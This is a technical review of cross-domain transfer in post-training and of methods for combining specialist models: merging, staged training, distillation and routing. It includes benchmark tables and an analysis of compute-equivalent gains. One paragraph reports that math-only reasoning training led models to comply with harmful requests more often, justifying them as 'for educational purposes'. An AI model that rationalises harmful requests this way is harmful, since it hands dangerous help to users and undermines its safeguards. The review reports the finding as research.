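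Transfer from mathematics to puzzles looks much weaker than the reverse. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, while models trained on mathematics or science stayed at roughly 30%. Training in any other domain brought little or no improvement on a puzzle test, although mathematics and science showed more transfer. The proposed explanation is that logic problems and puzzles of these kinds were rare in the pretraining data. Puzzle training could help a model use the large amount of mathematics in its pretraining data, but mathematical training cannot bring out puzzle skills that the model never acquired. If this is right, transfer should be strongest towards fields that the pretraining data cover well.

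The way training rewards answers can matter more than the subject of the training. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares training on problems with checkable answers and training on ordinary chat requests, where a second model rated the answers. Chat training improved results on mathematics and programming tests nearly as much as mathematical training did, but mathematical training did not bring comparable gains on open-ended requests. Those gains required the second model's ratings, and they grew as the training requests became more open-ended. With a program that only checked answers, they soon levelled off whatever the model trained on.

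The chat result works as a control for other experiments. Training on chat requests improves programming almost as much as training on mathematics does, so a programming gain after mathematics training may have little to do with mathematical reasoning. The pattern held across several models, though all were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

### Losses outside the target

Training aimed at one ability can also make a model worse at that ability. In *MMPostTrainBench*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six AI research agents try to improve Qwen3-Omni-30B, a model that handles text, images, audio and video. For each of eight tasks, an agent had eight processors and up to 24 hours, and it chose its own data and training methods. Averaged over three runs, the result was worse than the starting model in 25 of the 48 combinations of agent and task (52.1%). This figure covers only the ability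 the agent was trying to improve, so it doesn't measure transfer to other abilities.

Liu and colleagues tested one trained model from each combination on two abilities that the training did not target. The average of the two fell in 25 of 48 cases, rose in 22 and stayed the same in one. The change was under two points in 38 cases, so many of these results could be due to chance. However, the largest loss, 15.31 points, was much bigger than the largest gain, 4.75 points.

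The largest loss followed training on JointAVBench, a multiple-choice test about sound and video on which "D" is the correct answer 91.58% of the time. The trained model chose "D" for 65.91% of the questions, and this bias may have made its answers worse elsewhere. The agents picked the training data, so nobody ensured that it excluded the outside abilities, and the comparison had no matched control. The comparison is better evidence of what happens in practice when automated agents train a model than of whether training in one domain helps another.

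The outcome also depends on the starting model. In *TorchUMM*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied several post-training methods to models that both interpret and generate images. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, cut one model's score for matching images to detailed descriptions from 71.29 to 22.16, while another model's results stayed fairly stable. A method called IRG, which inserts reasoning into image generation, lowered the Bagel model's score on questions about images from 65.9 to 40.7 but raised one of its image-editing scores from 4.18 to 4.54.

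### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning can do as well as reinforcement learning, or better, with suitable data. It disputes the common view that reinforcement learning generalises whereas fine-tuning leads a model to memorise. According to the paper's summary of work by Huan and colleagues, models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning improved in other domains, but fine-tuned models often got worse at tasks that did not involve reasoning.

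In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how much of the difference between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning comes from the amount of data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics and tested it on twelve sets of general reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the mathematics average from 42.7 to 50.9 and the general average from 33.8 to 43.8. Fine-tuning on one correct solution per problem improved mathematics by a similar amount but improved general reasoning less.

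The comparison was unequal, however, because reinforcement learning used eight attempts per problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the fine-tuning dataset in steps:

- With as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced, about 39,000, fine-tuning came close to it on general reasoning.
- With the incorrect attempts as well, about 138,000 in all, the two methods were about equal. Wrong attempts may still help because they often contain correct intermediate steps.
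- With 90% of the solutions from the model already trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from the larger Qwen3-14B, fine-tuning did better than reinforcement learning.

These results suggest that transfer across domains does not depend on the training method alone. They do not show that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, since the best dataset consisted mostly of solutions from a model trained with reinforcement learning.

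The size of the transfer is also doubtful. Three of the twelve tests account for about 80% of the rise in the general average. The score on one of these, MMLU-Pro, rose from 9.2% to 45.7%. Its questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should yield around 10%, yet some of the fine-tuned models scored about 1%. Scores so far below guessing suggest the scoring program often could not find an answer in the response. Part of the improvement is therefore probably a change in answer format, and a control trained on other data could have measured how large that part was.

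Short training runs can also hide transfer. After one pass through Ren and colleagues' mathematics examples, the model improved in mathematics but gained little on some programming and science tests and got worse at following instructions. By the eighth pass, most of these scores had risen above their starting level. Repetition mattered even with the number and size of training updates held fixed. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, rose from 44.1% to 59.9% after eight passes through 2,500 examples, but only to 46.8% after one pass through 20,000. A researcher who ran only the single pass could easily have concluded that training on mathematics does not help with science.

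### What makes transfer more likely

Transfer between domains seems to depend more on a procedure that is useful in both than on a shared subject. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on several datasets. One contained the mathematics examples with the long reasoning removed, leaving only the final worked solution. Another contained reasoning about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

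| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA Diamond | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with long reasoning | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Mathematics, final solutions only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Lower-quality mathematics solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

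Training with reasoning on a simple number game, Countdown, improved programming and science more than training without reasoning on varied mathematics problems. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to check its work and backtrack when an approach failed, much as Ritchie and colleagues suggest for office tasks. As with other reasoning models, some of the gain probably comes from longer answers. However, the Countdown model became slightly worse at following instructions, as the table shows.

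The evidence on variety is mixed. Hou and colleagues used a language model to label the methods in their mathematics solutions and found 138, many of them very rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and models trained on them used these methods more often and solved more general questions with them. Yu and colleagues, however, found that for each of the six models, at least one single code category gave a higher overall average than a balanced mixture of all ten with the same number of examples. The differences were 0.5 to 1.2 points. This is weak evidence against variety, because picking the best of ten categories after seeing the results favours the single categories.

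Stronger models also show more transfer. In a study by Ren and colleagues, a 14-billion-parameter model gained 17.6 points in programming and 19.2 on GPQA Diamond, while an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, trained on the same mathematics data, gained 1.9 and 8.8. Still smaller models improved little or got worse, and tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its useful steps. Boizard and colleagues similarly found that reasoning data harmed performance outside mathematics much more in small models than in larger ones. Size is not the only factor, since InternLM2.5, an older model with 20 billion parameters, gained 8.4 points in programming, less than half the 14-billion-parameter model's gain. Most controlled experiments use small models because they cost less to train, so their results may understate transfer in the most capable systems.

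Transfer can also weaken a model's safeguards. Ren and colleagues trained models to reason using mathematics alone, and the models then complied with harmful requests more often. The models would justify a request in their reasoning, for instance as being "for educational purposes", and then answer it. The effect was much larger with long reasoning than with final solutions only, so Ren and colleagues attribute it to the reasoning procedure rather than the mathematical content.

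## Combining several enhancements in one system

Training in one domain transfers unevenly to others, so developers who want a model that is good at mathematics, web search and customer service usually train for each and then combine the results. They can mix the training data, train in stages, merge the weights (parameters) of specialist models, use several specialists to train one student model, or keep the specialists separate and send each task to the right one. They can also add tools, scaffolds and answer selection to the trained model. These methods differ greatly in how much of each specialist's gain they preserve.

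### Four specialists to combine

In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B-Base. They first used reinforcement learning to train four separate copies, one each for competition mathematics, answering factual questions with a search engine, e-commerce customer service and following precise instructions. Before reinforcement learning, the search and e-commerce copies needed fine-tuning on successful attempts to learn how to call tools.

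| Model | AIME26 (mathematics) | Natural Questions (search) | τ³-Retail (e-commerce) | IF-Eval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 6.46 | 13.3 | 3.5 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics specialist | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search specialist | 9.79 | 49.9 | 2.7 | 62.4 |
| E-commerce specialist | 6.25 | 19.3 | 33.2 | 40.1 |
| Instruction specialist | 0.00 | 26.4 | 4.6 | 86.2 |

Each specialist is far ahead on its own test. All four improved on Natural Questions, but the instruction specialist could no longer solve any AIME26 problems. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes the same pattern in five specialists that handle both images and text, where each leads in its own domain and trails elsewhere.

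A useful measure of a combination is the share of each specialist's gain that it keeps:

share kept = (combined model's score − starting score) / (specialist's score − starting score).

A share of 100% means that the combined model equals the specialist in the specialist's own domain.

### Training on mixed data

The most direct method is to pool the tasks from all domains and train one model on them. The developer decides what fraction of each batch comes from each domain, scores every attempt with the reward for its domain, and updates the model on the whole batch. This needs no separate combining step, but every training environment has to run at once, and a problem in one domain can force the developer to restart the entire run. The typical failure is interference, where an update that helps one domain undoes progress in another.

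In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared mixed training with five alternatives. They fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on examples from three domains, then trained a specialist in each domain with reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of each specialist's gain that the combined models kept, calculated from the published scores.

| Method | Mathematics | Following instructions | Software engineering | Average |
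|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on mixed data | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning in stages | 57% | 98% | 78% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on the specialists' answers | 81% | 101% | 65% | 82% |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Adding the specialists' weight changes | 73% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

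Mixed training kept most of the gain in every domain. It scored only slightly below multi-teacher distillation, the method the paper proposes. In software engineering the two differ by 1.6 points, or eight tasks out of 500, and each model attempted each task only once. The table is good evidence that plain averaging does badly but weak evidence of how the best few methods rank.

### Training in successive stages

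In staged training, the model learns one domain after another, and each stage starts from the previous stage's checkpoint (a saved copy of the model). The developer needs only one environment at a time and can add a domain later without repeating the earlier ones. However, the stages cannot run in parallel, and each may damage what the model learned before, which researchers call forgetting.

Wang and colleagues trained the base model on their four domains in a fixed order and tested it after each stage.

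| After training on | AIME26 | Natural Questions | τ³-Retail | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.83 | 22.0 | 2.3 | 43.3 |
| Search | 23.33 | 45.2 | 2.0 | 39.8 |
| E-commerce | 6.04 | 14.6 | 34.0 | 41.3 |
| Following instructions | 10.21 | 33.5 | 29.6 | 84.8 |

Search training reduced mathematics performance only slightly, but e-commerce training erased almost all the earlier gains. The final model scored 10.21 on AIME26 and 33.5 on Natural Questions, compared with 25.83 and 49.9 for the specialist models.

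One possible cause is the fine-tuning at the start of the e-commerce stage, since fine-tuning typically changed the weights three to seven times as much as reinforcement learning did. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the search stage also began with fine-tuning. The model had also kept some of its search ability. Its score on Natural Questions rose from 14.6 to 33.5 during the last stage, which involved no search training, so part of the earlier drop was probably a failure to use that ability.

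Ma and colleagues also saw a previously learned skill decline. They trained on instructions, then mathematics, then software engineering, and mathematics performance got worse during the last stage. Each experiment used only one order, so they can't show which order is best.

Released models show milder losses. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compares nearly 30 pairs of models before and after a training stage. It tracks individual questions because an average can hide forgetting. If accuracy rises from 70% to 75%, the model may have started answering 5% of the questions correctly and lost none, or gained 15% and lost 10%.

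On a multiple-choice test, some apparent forgetting is just a lucky guess followed by an unlucky one. With *k* options, a model that guesses at random is wrong *k* − 1 times for every lucky success, so the share of lucky answers is the share of wrong answers divided by *k* − 1. The corrected measure is therefore

forgetting = *F* − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)/(*k* − 1),

where *F* is the share of questions that went from right to wrong, and *a*₁ and *a*₂ are the accuracies before and after training. In the example with 10% lost and four options, the correction is 0.30 × 0.25/3, or 2.5%, which leaves 7.5%.

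Forgetting was mostly low to moderate (Harmon and colleagues define moderate as 10% to 20%) in models given instruction tuning or reasoning training from a base model. It was higher on questions about culture and general knowledge, while performance on mathematics and logic improved. When reasoning training started from a model that already followed instructions, forgetting was high in models trained heavily on code alone and lower in models trained on a broad mixture. The broad mixtures came from different developers, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Some of the losses were failures of format. For example, a code-trained model might give a number when the question asked for a letter, or put its answer inside a program.

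### Merging weights

Specialists trained from the same model have the same number of parameters in the same arrangement, so a developer can combine them by arithmetic. If *θ*₀ is the list of the starting model's parameters and *θ*₁ to *θ*ₖ are those of *K* specialists, the merged model is

*θ* = *θ*₀ + *λ*₁(*θ*₁ − *θ*₀) + … + *λ*ₖ(*θ*ₖ − *θ*₀).

Each bracket is the change that one specialist's training made, and *λ* sets how strongly to apply it. The steps are to subtract the starting model from each specialist, choose the values of *λ*, add the scaled changes and test the result. This takes no training, so most of the work is testing different values of *λ*.

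Setting every *λ* to 1/*K* averages the specialists. With four specialists, the merged model gets only a quarter of each change, which may be too little for the new ability to appear. Larger values apply each change more fully, but the changes may then conflict. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, adding the changes kept 86% of the specialists' gains, while averaging kept 33%.

Wang and colleagues averaged the four checkpoints from staged training, not the four separate specialists. The merged model scored 14.79 on AIME26, 39.0 on Natural Questions, 11.8 on τ³-Retail and 74.6 on IF-Eval. Another merge, with 60% of the weight on the search checkpoint, scored 44.5 on search but only 0.89 on e-commerce. These figures need some caution because a separate table gives a search score of only 10.3 for a merge with apparently the same equal proportions as the main one. Wang and colleagues do not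 explain the difference.

Merging works much less well when the specialists' parameters have moved far from their starting point. In *Branch and Consolidate*, Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained six specialists at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, with large-scale fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. Three merging methods preserved only 24% to 42% of the average gain. The best, TIES, keeps only the largest 20% of each specialist's changes and picks one direction when specialists change a parameter in opposite directions. Adding the changes together preserved 37% of the gain, less than half the share that Ma and colleagues preserved with specialists trained only by reinforcement learning.

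To see why, Liang and colleagues moved the starting model's weights gradually towards each specialist's. In business understanding, a partial move produced most of the gain. In general reasoning and multi-step business tasks, the model improved little or got worse until it was close to the specialist. Averaging the weights moves the model only partway towards each specialist, and the merged model was worse than the starting model in both of these domains.

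Harmon and colleagues tried to undo forgetting by merging trained models with their own earlier checkpoints, but this did not reliably help. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a more elaborate method that records how two specialist models process a few hundred problems each, then solves directly for the weights of each layer in the combined model. On the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the combined model kept most of each specialist's gain in mathematics and code. Its average was higher than either specialist's because it covered both domains, though it did not necessarily beat each specialist in its own domain.

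### Training one model with several specialists

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher". The simplest version saves the specialists' answers, removes the bad ones and fine-tunes the student on the rest. Wang and colleagues used the final model from staged training as the student. Its scores recovered to 22.29 on AIME26 and 48.3 on Natural Questions, but fell from 29.6 to 22.3 on τ³-Retail and from 84.8 to 53.6 on IF-Eval. A shortage of examples can't explain the IF-Eval drop, because instruction following had the most examples, about 226,000.

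Saved answers also give the student no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation avoids this by having the student write the answers:

1. Give the student a task from one of the domains and let it answer.
2. Pass the answer to that domain's specialist, which calculates how probable it considers each possible next token at every point in the text.
3. Adjust the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.
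4. Repeat with tasks from all the domains.

The specialists themselves do not change. Because they give feedback on every token, the student learns more from each answer than it would from a single reward at the end. The usual measure of the difference at each point is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D*(*p*‖*q*) = Σ *p*(*v*) ln(*p*(*v*)/*q*(*v*)),

where *p*(*v*) and *q*(*v*) are the probabilities that the student and the specialist give to token *v*. Training reduces this quantity.

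This measure hardly penalises a student for abandoning a good option. Suppose the specialist is equally likely to begin with either of two search queries, while the student chooses the first 99% of the time. The reverse divergence is 0.64, and it rises only to 0.69 if the student never chooses the second query. The forward divergence, *D*(*q*‖*p*), is 1.61 at 99% and grows without limit as the student's probability for the second query approaches zero.

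MMOPD, the version in ACLArena, applies the reverse divergence everywhere and adds half of the forward divergence, computed over only the specialist's 16 most probable tokens, wherever the specialist is sufficiently uncertain. When Wang and colleagues used the reverse divergence alone to restore search ability, training collapsed. The specialist had assigned very low probabilities to some of the student's connecting words and endings, and the student eventually stopped finishing its answers. Training with the forward divergence alone was stable, but the student learned less.

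MMOPD drew equally on all four domains, with 3,000 tasks from each, and ran for 100 training steps.

| Test | After staged training | After MMOPD | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME26 | 10.21 | 21.25 | 25.83 |
| Natural Questions | 33.5 | 45.2 | 45.2 |
| τ³-Retail | 29.6 | 27.7 | 34.0 |
| IF-Eval | 84.8 | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 79.5 | 79.2 | – |
| IF-Bench (unfamiliar instructions) | 30.8 | 30.5 | – |

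Most of the losses are about as large as the variation between runs. MMOPD's teachers were the checkpoints saved after each stage, not the separately trained specialists. MMOPD recovered all of its search teacher's score, but that teacher already scored below the search specialist's 49.9.

Leaving a domain out of distillation can reduce the model's ability in that domain. Wang and colleagues also distilled only the search checkpoint into the model that had been trained on e-commerce. The Natural Questions score rose from 14.6 to 48.4, but the τ³-Retail score fell from 34.0 to 15.8. These figures contradict the paper's description of the e-commerce ability as largely preserved.

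Multi-teacher distillation kept 91% to 95% of the gains in the three domains that Ma and colleagues tested. In instruction following and software engineering, it plateaued after about 25,000 to 30,000 samples, compared with 150,000 to 180,000 per domain for mixed training. The distillation figure excludes the 150,000 to 175,000 samples already used to train each specialist, so the whole process takes more samples than mixed training. Distillation's practical advantages are that separate teams can train the specialists in parallel and that a failed run affects only one domain.

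A teacher that is too different from the student can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with a much larger and stronger Qwen3 model that had not been trained from the same starting point. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.31% to 51.56%, below its initial score, and with another version of the loss it fell to 0.42%.

The specialists' feedback can also be unbalanced. In experiments with three sizes of Qwen3.5, *Beyond Teacher Assignment* (2026) found that plain multi-teacher distillation did no better than distillation from the best single specialist. Feedback on following instructions varied several times as much as feedback on mathematics and dominated the updates. Rebalancing the feedback improved results, mostly by turning down the instruction feedback.

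### Developers' results

Many developers now train specialists and then distil them into one model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven specialists and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, while DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten teachers, according to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026). In Solar Open 2, adding specialists does not increase the teachers' computation per training batch, because only one specialist scores each answer. Distillation can still need a lot of hardware. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports 128 nodes of Nvidia's GB200 processors for its distillation.

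*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (Xiaomi, 2026) reports scores for the student, its teachers and the final model, which has 309 billion parameters. On seven of twelve benchmarks, the best teacher was a specialist.

| Test | Student before | Specialist | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
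| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (customer service) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |

The final model outperformed the specialist on five of the seven benchmarks that had one, but it kept only about a third of the specialist's gain in web research. The leads are small, and the two mathematics tests have only about 30 problems each. Xiaomi also combined the specialists' feedback with ordinary rewards by default, so some of the lead may come from additional reinforcement learning. On the five benchmarks without a specialist, the student acted as its own teacher, and the changes ranged from a gain of 4.1 points on difficult chat requests to a loss of 3.9 in creative writing.

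Kuaishou's specialists were harder to combine. Plain multi-teacher distillation kept only 30% of their average gain, and fine-tuning on their answers kept 11%. The best previous method reached 80%, and Liang and colleagues reached 97% with a recipe that made four main changes:

- The student starts from an average of its own weights and the specialists', which makes its probabilities more similar to theirs. Without this, the recipe's main stage kept 71% of the gain instead of 91%.
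- It trains on questions that a specialist gets right and the original student gets wrong. Random questions lowered the share to 77%.
- Every specialist has equal influence, however long its answers are. When every token counted equally, domains with long answers dominated and the share fell to 61%.
- A frozen copy of the student's starting point serves as an additional teacher, to limit how far training moves it. Removing this copy also lowered the share to 61%.

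A short final stage then focused on general reasoning, the weakest domain, and raised the overall share from 91% to 97%. Combining the specialists took 585 processor-hours, not counting the time spent training them.

The percentages make the differences look larger than they are. The specialists were only 3.57 points better than the student on average, so a one-point difference in the average score changes the share of the gain kept by 28 percentage points. Most of the tests are internal to Kuaishou, but the recipe also kept 97.5% of the gain in a public setting with five specialists and a 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 94.1% for the best previous method.

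### Routing tasks to separate specialists

A developer can avoid merging by keeping every specialist and sending each task to the right one. If the choice is always correct, the system keeps each specialist's full gain. However, the developer has to store and run several models.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) trains far fewer numbers than full fine-tuning. It freezes a table of weights *W* and learns a small correction *BA*, the product of two narrow tables, so the model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the narrow dimension is 16, *B* and *A* together have about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*.

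Wang and colleagues froze a shared model fine-tuned on all the specialists' answers, then used reinforcement learning to train a separate LoRA correction for each domain. The system chooses which correction to apply based on the task's instructions and tools. It scored 49.7 on Natural Questions, 32.9 on τ³-Retail and 85.0 on IF-Eval, all close to the specialists' scores. On AIME26 it scored 21.04, slightly below the shared model's 22.29, so the mathematics correction apparently did not help.

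Routing is easy on the benchmarks because a customer-service task comes with customer-service tools. Wang and colleagues did not test tasks whose domain is unclear or changes during a conversation, or tasks that require two specialists at once. For example, a request to search for recent prices and then calculate a budget could need both the search and mathematics corrections.

### Adding tools, scaffolds and answer selection

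Tools, scaffolds and answer selection leave the model's weights unchanged. When a developer combines them, the scaffold carries out the model's tool calls, and the selection rule chooses among several complete runs of the scaffold. This multiplies the number of model calls, so a system that makes eight attempts at a task, with 30 calls per attempt, uses 240 calls.

The layers work together only if the model uses the format the scaffold expects. In ACLArena, reinforcement learning on search without earlier fine-tuning led to frequent format errors and unfinished answers. Wang and colleagues also converted all tool calls in their training data to one format so a single program could read them. Later training can break this compatibility. A model that starts wrapping its answers in code, as some models in the forgetting study did, may still answer correctly but fail in a scaffold that expects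 plain text.

Answer selection helps only if the attempts differ. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on every question of a yes-or-no test. With three independent attempts, a majority vote is right 64.8% of the time, and at least one attempt is right 93.6% of the time. If the attempts always give the same answer, selection adds nothing. Training that makes a model's answers more uniform could therefore reduce the benefit of selection even as it improves single attempts.

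There is still little evidence on how much these enhancements add when developers combine them. Xiaomi trained MiMo-V2-Flash to write software in a scaffold with three tools, for running commands, editing text and finishing the task, but *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* does not test how much each part contributed.

### Coverage and the specialists' own domains

Almost all combinations in ACLArena had high coverage, but they differed widely in how much of the specialists' gains they kept. The table counts any rise over the base model as an improvement and includes seven tests that the training did not target directly.

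| Method | Tests improved (of 11) | Mathematics gain kept | Search gain kept | E-commerce gain kept | Instruction gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialists | 7 to 9 each | 100%* | 100%* | 100%* | 100%* |
| Staged training | 11 | 19% | 55% | 88% | 97% |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 11 | 82% | 96% | 63% | 19% |
| Averaging weights | 10 | 43% | 70% | 28% | 71% |
| MMOPD | 11 | 76% | 87% | 81% | 96% |
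| Routing with LoRA | 11 | 75% | 99% | 99% | 97% |

(* Each specialist in its own domain.)

Staged training, MMOPD and routing each improved all 11 tests, but staged training lost four-fifths of the mathematics gain, so counting improved tasks is not enough to judge a combination. Routing and multi-teacher distillation kept the most of the gains overall, and the mixed training that Ma and colleagues tested came close to distillation. Averaging weights lost the most in both studies, although adding weight changes can work well when the specialists have stayed close to their starting model.

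None of the combinations in the table beat a specialist on the test for that specialist's own domain, but some did on related tests. On other simple search questions, the routed system scored 57.7 and the search specialist scored 56.0. Combined models outside the table sometimes beat specialists directly. Kuaishou's final model scored 62.90 on perception tests against the specialist's 61.63, and MiMo-V2-Flash had its five small leads, but neither model beat all of its specialists.

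A combined model can also be the starting point for better specialists. Ma and colleagues retrained the mathematics and instruction specialists from their distilled model and then distilled them again. The distilled model's average share of the original specialists' gains rose from 94% to 99%, and the new specialists reached 103%.

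## Calculating whether the gains add up

When two enhancements improve the same task, the combined gain can be larger or smaller than the separate gains suggest, because the enhancements may correct different mistakes or largely the same ones. The simplest prediction is that their compute-equivalent gains (CEGs) multiply. Testing this requires measuring each enhancement alone and both together, on the same model and task. Most published results lack at least one of these measurements. Two experiments from 2026 tested every combination of a small set of tools or prompts, and in almost every setting the full set did no better than some smaller set.

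### The product rule

Suppose that a tool, A, has a CEG of 5 on some task and a prompt, B, has a CEG of 2. If B is worth a doubling of training compute whether or not the model has A, then A and B together are worth a tenfold increase. The CEGs multiply, so their logarithms add. The interaction measures any departure from this rule:

interaction = log CEG(A and B) − log CEG(A) − log CEG(B).

An interaction of zero means the CEGs multiply exactly. A negative value means the enhancements overlap or interfere with each other, and a positive value means each makes the other more useful.

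In the earlier algebra example, a tool with a CEG of 5 raised a model's score from 40% to 54%. At the same 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, a prompt with a CEG of 2 adds 6 points, so the model should reach 60% with both. If it reaches only 55%, the combined CEG is 10^(15/20), or 5.6. With base-10 logarithms, the interaction is 0.75 − 1, or −0.25, and the prompt multiplies the tool's CEG by only 1.1.

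On a straight line like this one, CEGs multiply if and only if gains in points add, but this stops being true near the top of a test, where the curve flattens. Suppose A and B each raise a score from 80% to 90%. On an S-shaped curve, each multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.25, so the product rule predicts about 95% for the two together. Someone adding points would expect 100% and find a negative interaction, even though the enhancements don't overlap.

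The rule applies only to enhancements that improve the same task. For example, a tool with a CEG of 20 in arithmetic and a prompt with a CEG of 20 in translation do not give a model a CEG of 400 on any task.

### How many combinations a full test needs

Testing two enhancements, A and B, requires four measurements: neither, A alone, B alone and both. Each further enhancement doubles the number of combinations, so a full factorial experiment, which tests all of them, has 2^*k* configurations for *k* enhancements. That is 32 for five enhancements and 1,024 for ten, and researchers have to run each configuration on every task, preferably several times.

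Most developers instead add one enhancement after another and report the score at each step. This cumulative table needs only *k* + 1 configurations for *k* enhancements, but each enhancement's measured gain depends on the order. If A and B each add 10 points alone, but the two together add 12, B appears to add 10 points when it comes first and 2 when it comes second. The steps always sum to the total because each starts from the previous score, so the table cannot show whether the separate gains would have added up.

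As a compromise, researchers can test fewer configurations: the plain model, each enhancement alone, the full set, and the full set with each enhancement removed in turn. For five enhancements, that takes 12 configurations. It shows whether an enhancement adds less to a model that already has the others than to the plain model.

### AlphaCode's cumulative table

AlphaCode, a 2022 system for solving programming-contest problems, generates many candidate programs, discards those that fail the problem's example tests, and submits ten of the rest. Davidson and colleagues compiled the results its developers got as they added six enhancements to a model with about 1 billion parameters, using 1,000 candidates per problem.

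| Enhancement added | Solve rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | – |
| Masked language modelling (predicting hidden words) | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering (adjusting how confident the model is in training) | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Tags and ratings (labels for a problem's topic and difficulty) | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Value conditioning (labelling solutions as right or wrong) | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| GOLD (a form of reinforcement learning from stored examples) | 12.4% | +1.8 |
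| Clustering (submitting programs that behave differently) | 12.2% | −0.2 |

With all six enhancements, a 300-million-parameter model solved 7.5% of the problems, more than the larger model did without any of them. The larger model took about 6.5 times as much compute to train, so the six together have a CEG above 6.

The developers tested only masked language modelling on the plain model. Value conditioning has the largest gain, but they measured it with three other enhancements already in place. Adding tags and ratings lowered the score, but leaving them out might not improve the final result, because they may have helped value conditioning, the next step. No row has value conditioning without them.

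Converting each step into a CEG would not show whether the gains add up, because the steps' CEGs multiply to the total CEG however strongly the enhancements interact. With all the enhancements, the larger model scored 4.7 points higher than the smaller one. If models without enhancements improved at the same rate, the total gain of 5.5 points would be a CEG of about 9. The six steps would have CEGs of 0.96, 1.5, 0.70, 4.5, 2.0 and 0.92, which also multiply to about 9.

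AlphaCode also offers limited evidence about a seventh enhancement, generating more candidates. With the other six in place, the 300-million-parameter model with 1 million candidates outperformed a 9-billion-parameter model with 1,000, which gives a CEG above 100. The combined CEG of the six enhancements stayed above 5 at 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million candidates, so extra candidates did not make them redundant. These CEGs are lower bounds, so the differences between them do not measure how the enhancements interact.

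### Minerva's missing measurement

Minerva comes closer to a complete test because it has only two enhancements, fine-tuning on scientific papers and majority voting. Davidson and colleagues estimated CEGs for fine-tuning alone and for both together, using a straight line for each benchmark. Dividing the combined CEG by the CEG for fine-tuning gives the factor that voting added to the fine-tuned model. The last column compares the gains in points. On a straight line, these gains are proportional to the logarithms of the CEGs.

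| Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning and voting | Factor added by voting | Voting's added points as a share of fine-tuning's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 1,700 | 1,200,000 | 706 | 88% |
| OCWCourses (university problems) | 67 | 2,400 | 36 | 85% |
| GSM8k (school word problems) | 5 | 6 | 1.2 | 11% |
| MMLU-STEM (science and technology questions) | 5 | 12 | 2.4 | 54% |

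The table has no row for voting alone, so the two largest factors can't show whether fine-tuning and voting strengthen each other. On MATH, the interaction is log 706 minus the log of the CEG for voting alone. It would be strongly positive if that CEG were 50 and negative if it were 5,000. The fitted line that inflated fine-tuning's CEG to 1,700 also inflates the factor of 706. Voting added slightly fewer points than fine-tuning had.

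The comparison between benchmarks is also uneven, because voting multiplied the compute per answer by more than 64 on the two harder benchmarks and by more than 16 on the others.

An outside figure can stand in for the missing GSM8k row. Lifland, Becker and Campos calculated a CEG of 1.7 for majority voting in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, using the scores of two other Google models, LaMDA and PaLM. Voting raised Minerva's CEG by a factor of only about 1.2, which suggests an interaction of −0.15, or a combined CEG about 30% below the product. This is weak evidence, because the models and the fitted lines differ and the published CEGs of 5 and 6 are rounded.

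Davidson and colleagues found the highest CEGs for combinations of enhancements. But they suspected that enhancements aimed at the same task overlap, so that their CEGs can't simply be multiplied, because the product of many CEGs soon becomes implausibly large.

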